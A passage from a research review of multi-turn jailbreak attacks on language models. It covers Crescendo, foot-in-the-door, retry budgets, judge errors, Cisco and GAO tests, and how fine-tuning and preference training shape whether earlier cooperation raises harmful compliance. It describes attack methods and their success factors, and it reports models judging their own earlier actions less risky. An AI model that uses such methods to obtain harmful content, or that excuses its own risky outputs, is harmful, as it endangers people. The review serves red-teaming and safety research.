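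These results fit the explanation that earlier content makes the request look innocent. They also fit the precedent hypothesis, because a pasted record of an assistant complying is still a precedent.

The test does not exclude every form of loyalty, because the model might stay consistent with the assistant character wherever that character's lines appear. A conversation pasted into one message still reads like a dialogue, and in Anthropic's many-shot experiments the model identified which speaker was the assistant even when the labels were unrelated words.

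The evidence also comes from two small models of the same family, both from 2024, and from five conversations that the researchers chose because the attack had worked. The hidden-reply test shows how a model represents a harmful reply that is already in the conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model would have written that reply without access to its earlier ones.

### What the probes may have detected

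The probes were trained on single exchanges, so their high accuracy on those exchanges doesn't guarantee that their readings mean the same thing late in a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be responding to some difference other than harmfulness.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that, at the start of a conversation, cleanly separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. The user then announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of reversed answers followed. After that, false answers fell where true ones had been along this direction. It had apparently been tracking something closer to "the answer expected here" than to truth.

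The researchers fitted a new direction that still worked on opposite day, then replayed longer conversations, including one in which a model discusses its own consciousness. True and false answers about the conversation's subject again swapped positions along the direction, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. A probe for harm could fail in a similar way, labelling a reply late in a Crescendo conversation harmless only because the earlier turns made it likely.

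This problem affects the claim that the model represents its output as harmless more than the comparison of labels. The probe gave nearly the same readings with and without separate assistant turns, whatever it was detecting. But a probe that tracks the wrong property could miss a real difference between the two versions. The model's harmful replies to four of the five single-message versions are therefore better evidence that the labels were unnecessary, though five versions is a very small sample.

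Lampinen and colleagues also found that replaying conversations Gemma had not written changed its representations in much the same way as holding a similar conversation with it directly. A script written by another model also changed them. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the context clearly presented it as a story. So it seems that the text must look like a conversation the model is taking part in, but the model need not have written its side. The drift tests on coding sessions agree with this, since most of the models in them were continuing replies that Claude had written.

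### How earlier replies matter through their content

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* (Du, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a model's earlier replies influence whether an attack succeeds. In successful attacks, the model paid less attention to the harmful words in the last request and more to the earlier conversation, especially its own replies. This is a correlation from 22 successful attacks on one older model, so the shift in attention may not have caused the success.

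*Response Attack* (Ziqi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a mildly harmful earlier reply can prime a model to produce more explicit harmful content, and the attack worked on eight models. The researchers inserted the earlier replies themselves, so the effect did not require the model to have written them.

Models also reuse content from earlier replies in ordinary tasks. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code using one method of data analysis and later asked for a different method. The model wrote correct code without its earlier reply in the context, but with that reply it copied a setting from the first method and introduced a bug. In the study's main experiments, the earlier replies came from public conversation logs, so models can rely too heavily on replies they did not write.

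Li and colleagues measured how much a model's own replies affect its later work by replacing them with "Acknowledged". The replacement raised the final score by an average of 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, across five models and six kinds of task. In a smaller set of conversations, "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and filler as long as the original replies raised it by 0.068. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the context.

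They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. On average, 57.6% of these replacements left the final score unchanged, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the score. The selection of conversations partly explains the second figure, because a conversation that has already failed a pass-or-fail task can only stay the same or improve. Still, the influence seems to come from particular replies, as we would expect if their content is what matters.

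### Evidence for loyalty

The best evidence that models favour their own answers comes from factual questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In some trials the model's first answer was still visible, and in others "xx" replaced it.

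The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it changed its answer in 39.2% of trials with the first answer visible and in 85.0% with it hidden. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so an ideal reasoner would have ignored it.

In a further experiment, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with the model departing from the first answer in 33.2% of trials when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This result would be expected if the model were loyal to its own answers, and is hard to explain as sensitivity to any text in the context.

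A model does not always stick to an answer presented as its own. In an easy task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers showed it the wrong answer as if that had been its first choice. It abandoned that answer 74.5% of the time. A model could also keep its answer to the same question without granting a new and more harmful request.

Models also correct their own mistakes less often than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. The measure was

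blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error would reach it in about 28% of cases after the same error in its own reply.

The two conditions differ in more than who wrote the error. The model is partway through a reply in one and starting a new reply in the other, and Tsui notes that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A tendency to finish a reply in the direction it started would explain the blind spot more simply than a commitment to past answers would.

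In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often judge an action to be less risky when it appears as their own earlier turn, especially if they actually produced it. Just telling the model who produced the action makes little difference. In the latitude experiment, however, a statement about authorship was enough to remove the effect.

Meincke and colleagues' study of persuasion provides a similar hint for harmful requests. The assistant's answer to an easier question raised compliance, while the user's notes did not. This conflicts with the finding that assistant labels make almost no difference, but the answer and the notes were different texts, so the difference in compliance may not be due to who wrote them.

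### Can a model tell which words are its own?

Loyalty requires the model to recognize its own replies, perhaps by its usual wording. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replies to the same 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other models. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible.

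Entropy was lowest when the model read its own replies, especially when they carried the assistant label, so wording and label each had an effect. The version of the model without chat training did not have lower entropy on its own text. Across chat models, this reduction was absent at about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy) at about 70 billion.

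A larger model might therefore respond differently to its own words, even though labels had almost no effect on the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. But a model that is more certain of the next word when continuing its own text is not necessarily more likely to comply, because it could just as well continue a refusal.

The result also makes experiments with inserted replies harder to interpret. Dai and Patel, for example, used demonstrations that a different, modified model had written. If a model responds more strongly to its own wording, such experiments could underestimate the effect of replies it writes itself.

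A model can respond to familiar wording without knowing that it wrote the text. Researchers still disagree about whether models can identify their own text when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies in which models did better than chance and one in which ten models rarely did.

The label is easier to study, because researchers can assign the same text to different speakers. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Yuchen Li, Xintong Li and colleagues (2026) put short neutral descriptions in an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations of 25 open models. In 13 of them, the activations for the assistant version differed from those for the user and system versions, which resembled each other. The other 12 models did not show this pattern.

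Only seven of the 13 could also use the mark to identify who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was not. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that carried the mark with the values from the user version. Six of these models, one of them tested in two modes, almost entirely stopped attributing the message to themselves but could still report its last number and do unrelated multiplication.

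The mark can also affect behaviour when nobody asks who wrote a message. In a guessing game, one message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. Several models acted as the chooser when the message was their own and as the guesser when it was the user's, and editing the mark could switch their role.

These models can clearly treat turns labelled as their own differently, but the texts were harmless and the models had not written them. Labels might also affect refusal in some models and not in others, which would help explain why the evidence conflicts.

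### An experiment that would settle the question

An experiment could settle the question by putting identical text before a harmful request and changing only who appears to have written it. Each conversation would contain an easier request of the same kind, a full answer to it, and then the target request. The answer would be an assistant turn in one version and a user message in the other. If models try to stay consistent with their own earlier replies, they should comply more often after the assistant turn, but if they respond to the text alone, the two rates should be equal.

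Moving the answer into a user message also changes what the user seems to know, and someone who already has one answer may look more or less suspicious. A third version would avoid this by leaving the answer in the assistant turn and adding a note that a different model wrote it. A control version, with a note of the same length saying that the assistant wrote it, would show whether adding any note has an effect.

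Researchers should word each version in several ways, since small changes in wording had large effects in the persuasion study, and should use target requests that the model sometimes answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference when compliance is near 50%, they would need about 1,600 independent conversations per version.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with a refusal in place of the answer. If the model stays consistent with its earlier replies, it should comply less after its own refusal than after the same refusal from another speaker. A second series could keep the assistant label and compare the model's own wording with another model's version of the same answer.

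With open models, researchers could also edit the internal mark of authorship without changing any words or labels. If removing the mark reduced compliance, and random edits of the same size did not, the model must have been giving the earlier answer extra weight because it treated that answer as its own.

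## How often do multi-turn attacks succeed, and is earlier cooperation the reason?

Multi-turn attacks often get harmful content from models that refuse direct requests. One common explanation is that the conversation gradually weakens the model's refusals. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports that long interactions "appear to erode" a model's defences. But a conversation also gives the attacker more tries and a chance to learn from each reply. Both would raise the success rate even if the model's earlier answers didn't affect how it treated the next request.

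### How the attacks developed

In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. The same year, Nathaniel Li and colleagues had human testers attack models through conversation. In 2025, Weng, Jin and colleagues turned the foot-in-the-door technique into an automated attack.

According to *M2S* (2025), Li's team found that the human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, while automated single-message attacks on strong defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. These attacks differed in who or what was attacking as well as in the number of messages. A skilled person limited to one message per conversation but free to start as many conversations as they liked might also have done much better than the automated attacks.

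### The effect of repeated tries

Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request 10% of the time, whatever came before it. A tester who makes the request ten times in one conversation will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Compared with a single direct request, the conversation seems to raise compliance from 10% to 65%, even though the earlier replies had no effect on the later ones.

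Repeated tries could account for most of the rise in attack success that *AutoAdv* reports, from 35% with one turn to 86% with five. Five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. *AutoAdv* attributes the rise to the attacker's adaptation to feedback and the gradual build-up of the conversation. Both may have contributed, but the two percentages alone are not evidence that they did.

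The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, so it overstates how much retries help. If a model always answers one request in ten and never answers the other nine, the success rate is 10% whether each request is tried once or ten times. An average of 10% on one try could therefore become anything from 10% to 65% after ten.

The *MultiBreak* benchmark (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures success rates using 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful aims. The user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. On one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 26.6% of the scripts succeeded on the first try, 66.5% within five tries and 77.9% within ten. The formula, which assumes that all scripts are equally likely to succeed, would have given 79% within five tries and 95% within ten.

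So retrying helped less than the formula implies, but it still almost tripled the success rate. Every try used the same user messages, so the increase did not come from better wording or a longer build-up. Some of it may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which missed many harmful replies from this model. More tries gave it more chances to flag one. The judge was more reliable on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where ten tries raised the success rate of RedQueen, an older collection of scripts, from 38.3% to 89.0%.

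### Search budgets and judges

Attack designers also differ in how many tries they allow and what they count as success. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench.

They first ran each attack roughly as its designers had, allowing up to 50 interactions with the model. They then limited every attack to ten interactions and three retries per turn, and did not let it start again after failing. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if three judges all agreed. The table gives the success rates on GPT-5, in percent.

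| Attack | Own judge, original budget | Three judges, original budget | Three judges, limited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

The foot-in-the-door attack, the one most directly based on earlier compliance, fell from second place to last, mainly because of the judges rather than the smaller budget. With its own judge, the smaller budget lowered its success rate only to 65.4%. In most of the conversations that its own judge counted as successes, at least one of the other two judges disagreed. These conversations may contain some useful information without giving the user what they originally asked for.

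The three-judge rule probably misses some real successes. If each judge recognises 80% of them and the judges' mistakes are independent, all three will recognise only 51%. An attack that uses its own lenient judge to decide when to stop may also end a conversation before the model has given all the harmful content it would have. The true rate for the foot-in-the-door attack on GPT-5 could therefore be well above 7.6%, but 71.1% is a poor estimate of how often the attack obtained the full harmful content.

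The smaller budget had its largest effects on other attacks. On GPT-4o, it cut ActorBreaker's success rate, as scored by its own judge, from 64.8% to 30.8%, because ActorBreaker relies on switching to a new approach when one fails. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also found that rerunning Crescendo with some randomness in its wording eventually worked about as well as preparing a different strategy for every run.

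Even under the strictest conditions, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o, 63.5% to Llama-3-70B and 45.9% to Llama-3-8B. These models are now old, but the result shows that multi-turn attacks can succeed often without a large budget or a lenient judge. It does not show whether the model's earlier answers were responsible, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the final requests without the earlier conversation.

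### How judges' mistakes add up

A longer conversation gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of refusals as harmful, and a tester counts a conversation as a successful attack if the judge marks any reply in it as harmful. A model that refuses ten times in every conversation will then appear to fail in 40% of conversations, compared with 5% for single requests. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so checking its accuracy on individual replies would not reveal the problem.

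Automated judges can also undercount successful attacks by just as much. Song and colleagues used two main judges, Meta's Llama Guard and a GPT model, and compared samples of their verdicts with those of human readers. On DeepSeek-7B, the first-try success rate was 83.3% according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to the GPT judge. Human readers agreed with Llama Guard on 77.2% of the sample and with the GPT judge on 13.4%.

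The GPT judge marked no harmless replies in this sample as harmful, so it disagreed with the readers only over replies that they considered harmful. The readers must therefore have judged at least 87% of the sample harmful, and the GPT judge missed nearly all of those replies. Llama Guard made the opposite mistake and marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful. With GPT-4.1-mini as the model under attack, the GPT judge did better than Llama Guard, agreeing with the readers on 91.3% of replies compared with 79.2%. A researcher therefore can't apply one correction for a judge's mistakes to every model.

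### What the attacker learns from a reply

An earlier reply can affect a later one in two ways. It stays in the model's context, where it might make the model more compliant, and it gives the attacker information. For example, if the reply flags a particular phrase, the attacker can leave that phrase out next time, which would help even if the model had no access to the earlier exchange.

Zhang and colleagues found signs that the second route matters. They replaced parts of Crescendo, one at a time, with the corresponding parts of other attacks. Changing the part that writes the messages had the largest effect, while changing the rules for rewording a failed message and for deciding when to retry had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two most successful attacks under the strictest conditions, write each message after reading the model's replies. The other three plan their messages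 before the conversation starts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better use of the replies may explain why Crescendo and X-Teaming were more successful.

Researchers can separate the two routes by independently varying whether the attacker uses the model's earlier replies and whether the model sees the earlier exchange, which gives four kinds of test.

| | The model sees only the latest message | The model sees the whole conversation |
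|---|---|---|
| **The attacker ignores earlier replies** | The same request, repeated | A fixed script, as in MultiBreak |
| **The attacker adapts to earlier replies** | A single message, rewritten after each failure | An adaptive conversation, as in Crescendo |

The conversation has affected the model if the two columns differ, and the attacker has benefited from the feedback if the two rows differ. The comparison is fair only if all four tests use the same harmful aims, the same number of tries and equally well-written messages. Most comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks match one try from the left column against several from the bottom-right cell, so they change the number of tries, the feedback and the context all at once.

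*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a better baseline by comparing multi-turn attacks of up to five turns with single-message attacks that make roughly the same number of calls to the model. One single-message attack, PAIR, reads the model's response and rewrites its message up to five times, but the model never sees the earlier versions. This gives the attacker feedback without putting any earlier cooperation in the context. However, the two kinds of attack still use different methods to write their messages, so one kind may simply have better messages.

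*David vs. Goliath* (2026) avoids much of this problem by training the same kind of attacker for both formats. The attacker is a model trained with reinforcement learning to get another AI agent past its safeguards. One version could use up to three turns, and the other had a single message with a larger token limit. On extremely difficult tasks, the best success rate during training was 77.4% for the multi-turn version and 73.1% for the single-turn version. The single-turn attacker used only about 70 tokens per message, far below its limit.

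The small gap suggests that a well-chosen message can work nearly as well as a short conversation. But three turns leave little room for gradual cooperation, and an attacker in training makes far more attempts against its target than a person using a chat window. Training may also have settled on short commands before finding any slower strategy that worked better.

### Conversations chosen because they worked

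Song and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn prompts with the same harmful aims, trying each prompt once. The multi-turn prompts succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single-turn prompts succeeded least often, six-turn prompts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

Giving each prompt one try removes the advantage of retrying, but the single messages and the conversations were still produced differently. A separate system called ADV-LLM wrote the single messages. To build the conversations, Song and colleagues trained models to write scripts, tested the scripts on five models, and kept those that succeeded often enough. They then trained the script-writing models on the successful scripts and repeated the process, so the finished conversations had been through many rounds of selection for success.

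This search raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by Llama Guard, from 10.8% for the initial collection of multi-turn prompts to 68.2% for the finished benchmark. Both collections consist of conversations, so the multi-turn format can't explain the 57-point difference. Better wording and the selection of successful scripts probably explain much of it. Llama Guard and a GPT judge also helped choose which scripts to keep, so some may have been kept because they misled those judges.

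The largest increases need particular caution because Song and colleagues picked out the categories with the lowest single-turn rates. Some of those rates will have been low partly by chance or because ADV-LLM wrote poor prompts for those categories. A second set of prompts would probably do better there, even if they were also single messages.

Selection can also mislead readers of transcripts. A transcript of a successful attack often shows several helpful replies followed by a harmful one, so the helpful replies look like the cause. Many other conversations with the same helpful replies may have ended in a refusal, but testers have less reason to publish them. To find out whether the earlier help mattered, a researcher would need to compare how often the final request succeeded with and without it, counting all the failures.

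### Putting the conversation into one message

*M2S* converts multi-turn attacks into single messages, and many of them still work. If these attacks depended on getting the model to agree to one thing after another, they should have stopped working when the attacker sent everything at once. The conversion was originally meant to save time, since human testers take a long time to carry out a successful conversation, while a single message is quick to send to many models.

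What this shows depends on whether the single message includes the model's replies. If it contains only the user's side of the conversation, the model has no earlier answers to follow. Neither general cooperation nor precedent can then explain a success, so the user's wording must be enough. If the message also quotes the model's replies, it still shows an assistant complying, and precedent could play a part. Microsoft's researchers moved Crescendo conversations into single messages, and four out of five still worked, but that result is ambiguous in the same way.

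Separate turns can add to an attack's success even if many attacks still work when compressed into a single message. If a set of attacks succeeds 80% of the time as conversations and 60% of the time as single messages, most of the attacks still work, but the conversation accounts for 20 percentage points. Compression can also hide the effect of the turns, because a long message in an unusual format may itself make a harmful request harder for the model to recognise. This could offset the loss from removing the turns and leave the two success rates the same.

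Compression is therefore good evidence that many successful attacks do not need a series of separate agreements, but weaker evidence of how much those agreements help when they are present. The controlled experiment in which an easier request raised compliance from 47% to 83% is more direct evidence of that, although it used borderline requests and no adaptive attacker.

### Cisco's tests of commercial models

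*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single messages, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

Many of the single messages used a known manipulation, such as impersonation or paraphrase, instead of asking directly, and Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The multi-turn attacks used different prompts and strategies, so subtracting one rate from the other doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Conley and Chang describe their comparison as "comparative rather than causal".

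It still helps to calculate how many independent single-message attempts would produce the multi-turn success rate. If S is the single-message rate and M is the multi-turn rate, the number is ln(1 − M) / ln(1 − S).

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
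| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 0.3 |

About ten independent tries would produce the ninefold increase for GPT-5.4, and between two and seven would produce the other increases in the table. Real tries are not fully independent, and some prompts are much harder than others, so it would probably take more tries than the table gives. The calculation shows that these increases could occur without any weakening of refusal, but it does not show that retries caused them.

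In contrast, attack success rates fell for Nova Lite and for the other two Amazon models, which had drops of 26 and 34 points. These rates should not have fallen if conversation generally made models more compliant and the two sets of prompts were equally strong. More likely, the prompts were not equally strong for every model. The Amazon models may have been especially vulnerable to some of the single-message manipulations.

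Crescendo had the lowest overall success rate of the five strategies, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. This is mild evidence against the idea that multi-turn attacks work by gradually building up cooperation. But Crescendo was among the best attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so its success seems to depend heavily on how well the testers carry it out. Success rates also varied far more between models than between strategies. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

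Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.8 percentage points, but that of single-message attacks by only 10.2. Reasoning may help a model detect that a conversation is leading to a harmful request, though the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways.

The multi-turn success rates are less precise than one would expect from 6,986 attacks. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and those within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. At a success rate near 25%, a model's margin of error is about four percentage points if its attacks are independent, and nearly nine if all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together. Even with the wider margin, the gap Conley and Chang found for Gemini 3 Pro would be large, but many of the Claude and smaller GPT models would be hard to rank.

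In an earlier study, Cisco tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, two to ten times as often as single messages, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got past the biological-weapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The success rates quoted, from 8% to 88% across 15 models, match those in the May report. Chang said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Persistence includes trying repeatedly and learning from refusals, so this warning would hold whether or not earlier cooperation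 has an effect.

### The US government's covert tests

*Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, GAO staff used the four platforms to seek information that could help someone plan an attack. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged feasible. The prompts triggered safeguards in every case, including refusals, content removal and account suspensions, but the testers got around them with common techniques.

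*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the tests, describes the procedure in more detail. The testers began with prewritten prompts from published research, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised messages in response to each platform's answers. A test ended as soon as a platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

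This stopping rule suits testing whether a determined person with limited AI knowledge can get such information. It doesn't give an attack success rate, because the testers made an unspecified number of tries and stopped once one worked. Four successes out of four means that every platform failed at least once within the time allowed, which a platform could do while refusing nearly every request.

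OpenAI's response to the office shows how different the two measures can be. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. If every reply had a 0.9% chance of falling short, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation, the probability of at least one such reply in 325 would be 95%. A platform can therefore fail a long test without becoming more compliant as the test goes on. However, the count is OpenAI's own assessment, and a few bad replies may be all an attacker needs.

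The order of events doesn't fit a simple account of cooperation either. The first prompts failed, and the testers got useful answers only after changing their approach. They may have built up smaller concessions, which would fit the precedent hypothesis. They may also have found a framing that made the request look innocent, or kept trying until a safeguard failed. GAO withheld the details of its prompts, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

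Neither Cisco nor the Accountability Office tested whether the successful final requests would have worked alone, with the same wording and the same number of tries. Neither replaced the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages. Their tests show that commercial safeguards could fail under sustained effort in 2026, but not how much of that failure was due to the model's earlier cooperation.

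## Which stages of training create or remove the habit?

Few developers release copies of a model from the middle of its training, so outsiders can't tell which stage shaped how ChatGPT or Claude responds to earlier cooperation. For most models, any account of where the habit comes from is therefore partly conjecture. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes the training data for its OLMo models and a checkpoint, or saved copy, from the end of each stage, so researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint.

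### What pretraining and imitation could teach

Pretraining may create the habit, because people in the training text often continue to behave as they have so far. A forum user who has answered three questions will usually answer a fourth, and a fictional character who helps with one burglary rarely objects to the next. A model trained to predict such text should learn to expect the same consistency from any speaker, including an assistant. This is conjecture, inferred from how prediction works, not from an experiment that removed such dialogue from the training text.

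If pretraining does create the habit, it seems to teach the model to continue a pattern of harmful answers more than to keep cooperating in general. In long-context experiments by Kim, Lee and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers after harmful examples but not after harmless ones.

Supervised fine-tuning could broaden the habit. It trains the model to imitate a helpful assistant, and in multi-turn transcripts nearly every helpful reply follows other helpful replies. If most refusals in the training set are responses to an opening message, a long cooperative history predicts another helpful reply.

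Suppose, with invented figures, that refusals make up 5% of replies to opening messages but only 1% of replies later in a conversation. The odds of a refusal are then about a fifth as high later on. If the model treats the position and content of a request as independent evidence, and refuses a particular request 90% of the time as an opening message, it will refuse the same request only 63% of the time later. A model that could judge every request perfectly from its content would gain nothing from using position. Harmful requests late in the training conversations would also discourage the model from relying on position, because doing so there favors answering requests it should refuse.

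The number of turns and the helpfulness of the earlier replies are correlated in such data, so the model could link refusal to either one. This kind of training could make refusal depend on the length of the conversation as easily as on earlier cooperation.

### What a real training set contains

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo models, lists the sources of their chat training data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.15 million prompts, including about 110,000 (5%) from three safety collections. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, describe this mixture as "primarily single-turn", though it included 200,000 simulated conversations about using software tools, 42% of which had several user turns. Some of the simulated conversations contained refusals, but these were due to missing information or tools rather than harm.

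The preference data covered about 260,000 prompts. About 10% came from the same safety collections, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations that the developers built by extending ordinary prompts. Neither stage had a dedicated set of examples in which the model refuses a request after a long run of harmless help.

OLMo's data therefore match the conjecture, but one open recipe doesn't show what commercial developers use. Some researchers do put refusals inside multi-turn conversations, as in the training set used in *X-Boundary* (2025).

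A shortage of multi-turn training examples lowers the quality of a model's replies in conversations. Graf and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's replies at the end of a conversation with its replies to the same requests sent alone. After supervised fine-tuning, a judge model preferred the reply from the conversation only 30.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Training on 10,000 more multi-turn conversations raised this to 42.9%. The result concerns helpfulness, so it doesn't show that refusals suffer in the same way.

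*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) measured behavior closer to refusal. It tested models that handle images and text and whose safety training had used only single turns. One model's safety score was 73.2 on single-turn tests and 26.9 on multi-turn tests, and another's fell from 73.5 to 23.8. The training may be responsible, but multi-turn tests can be harder for other reasons, which is also a problem when comparing single-message and multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn training improved both kinds of score, which is better evidence that the data mattered, although the new method changed more than the number of turns.

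A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model on the same harmful requests and refusals. The requests would open the conversation in one copy's data and follow a long harmless exchange in the other's. If single-turn safety data cause the habit, only the first copy should become more likely to comply with a harmful request after a long harmless exchange.

### The OLMo checkpoints

The most direct evidence on training stages comes from Dai and Patel, who repeated their regression on three successive checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The coefficient b2 measures how harmless demonstrations change compliance when the number of harmful ones is fixed. The table also gives each checkpoint's overall safety score from the OLMo developers' tests, where higher is safer.

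| Checkpoint | b2 | A 50% compliance rate after adding 63 harmless demonstrations | Developers' safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 59% | 92.1 |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | 49% | 88.9 |
| After final reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% | 89.5 |

For the first checkpoint, 63 harmless demonstrations add 0.092 × ln 64, or 0.38, to the log odds of compliance. This multiplies the odds by 1.47, which raises a 50% rate to 59% or a 10% rate to 14%. As in the main regression, the context always included harmful answers, so the harmless demonstrations strengthened an existing precedent for answering harmful requests.

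The effect was gone after preference optimisation, and the test was sensitive enough to have detected it. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for b2 of about −0.026 to +0.003. Even at the top of that range, 63 harmless demonstrations would raise a 50% compliance rate by less than half a percentage point.

Harmless examples made only one of the three checkpoints more compliant, and that checkpoint had the highest safety score. A developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect the weakness.

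Dai and Patel think that supervised fine-tuning may have left refusal entangled with general cooperativeness, and that preference optimisation separated the two. They call preference optimisation "the critical training stage" in their abstract, but when they summarise this result they say more cautiously that it "coincides with" the change. They leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to this separation.

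Between the first two checkpoints, the training method changed, the share of safety prompts doubled, dedicated multi-turn conversations were included for the first time, and the replies came from different models. Any of these four changes could have removed the effect.

The method itself gives some reason to expect a difference. OLMo's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same conversation and minimises

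−log σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is that probability before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training.

In preference training, the preferred and rejected replies follow the same conversation history. If a cooperative history made both replies more likely by the same factor, the two increases would cancel, and training would not reinforce the model's tendency to keep cooperating. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected reply, so it can reinforce that tendency whenever one helpful reply follows another.

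This explains why DPO doesn't necessarily strengthen the habit, but removing it probably requires pairs in which one reply refuses and the other complies. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes such pairs for a different model. That model's developers used a special instruction to make the fine-tuned model write a refusal, then trained it to prefer that refusal to its ordinary response. About half of OLMo's pairs instead combine a reply from a large model with one from a very small model. These pairs provide the useful contrast only when the large model refuses a harmful request and the small one complies.

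The final stage of reinforcement learning used general chat, mathematics and code. It lowered OLMo's overall compliance but left b2 almost unchanged.

We can't infer a general rule about these stages from one model family. OLMo's developers used one training recipe in one order, and Dai and Patel had only one checkpoint from each stage, so they could not vary the data and the method separately. Finished models from other developers also differ. Gemma and Llama showed dilution, while GPT-OSS showed slight amplification. Dai and Patel did not test OLMo's base model, so the amplification may have come from supervised fine-tuning or may already have been there before it.

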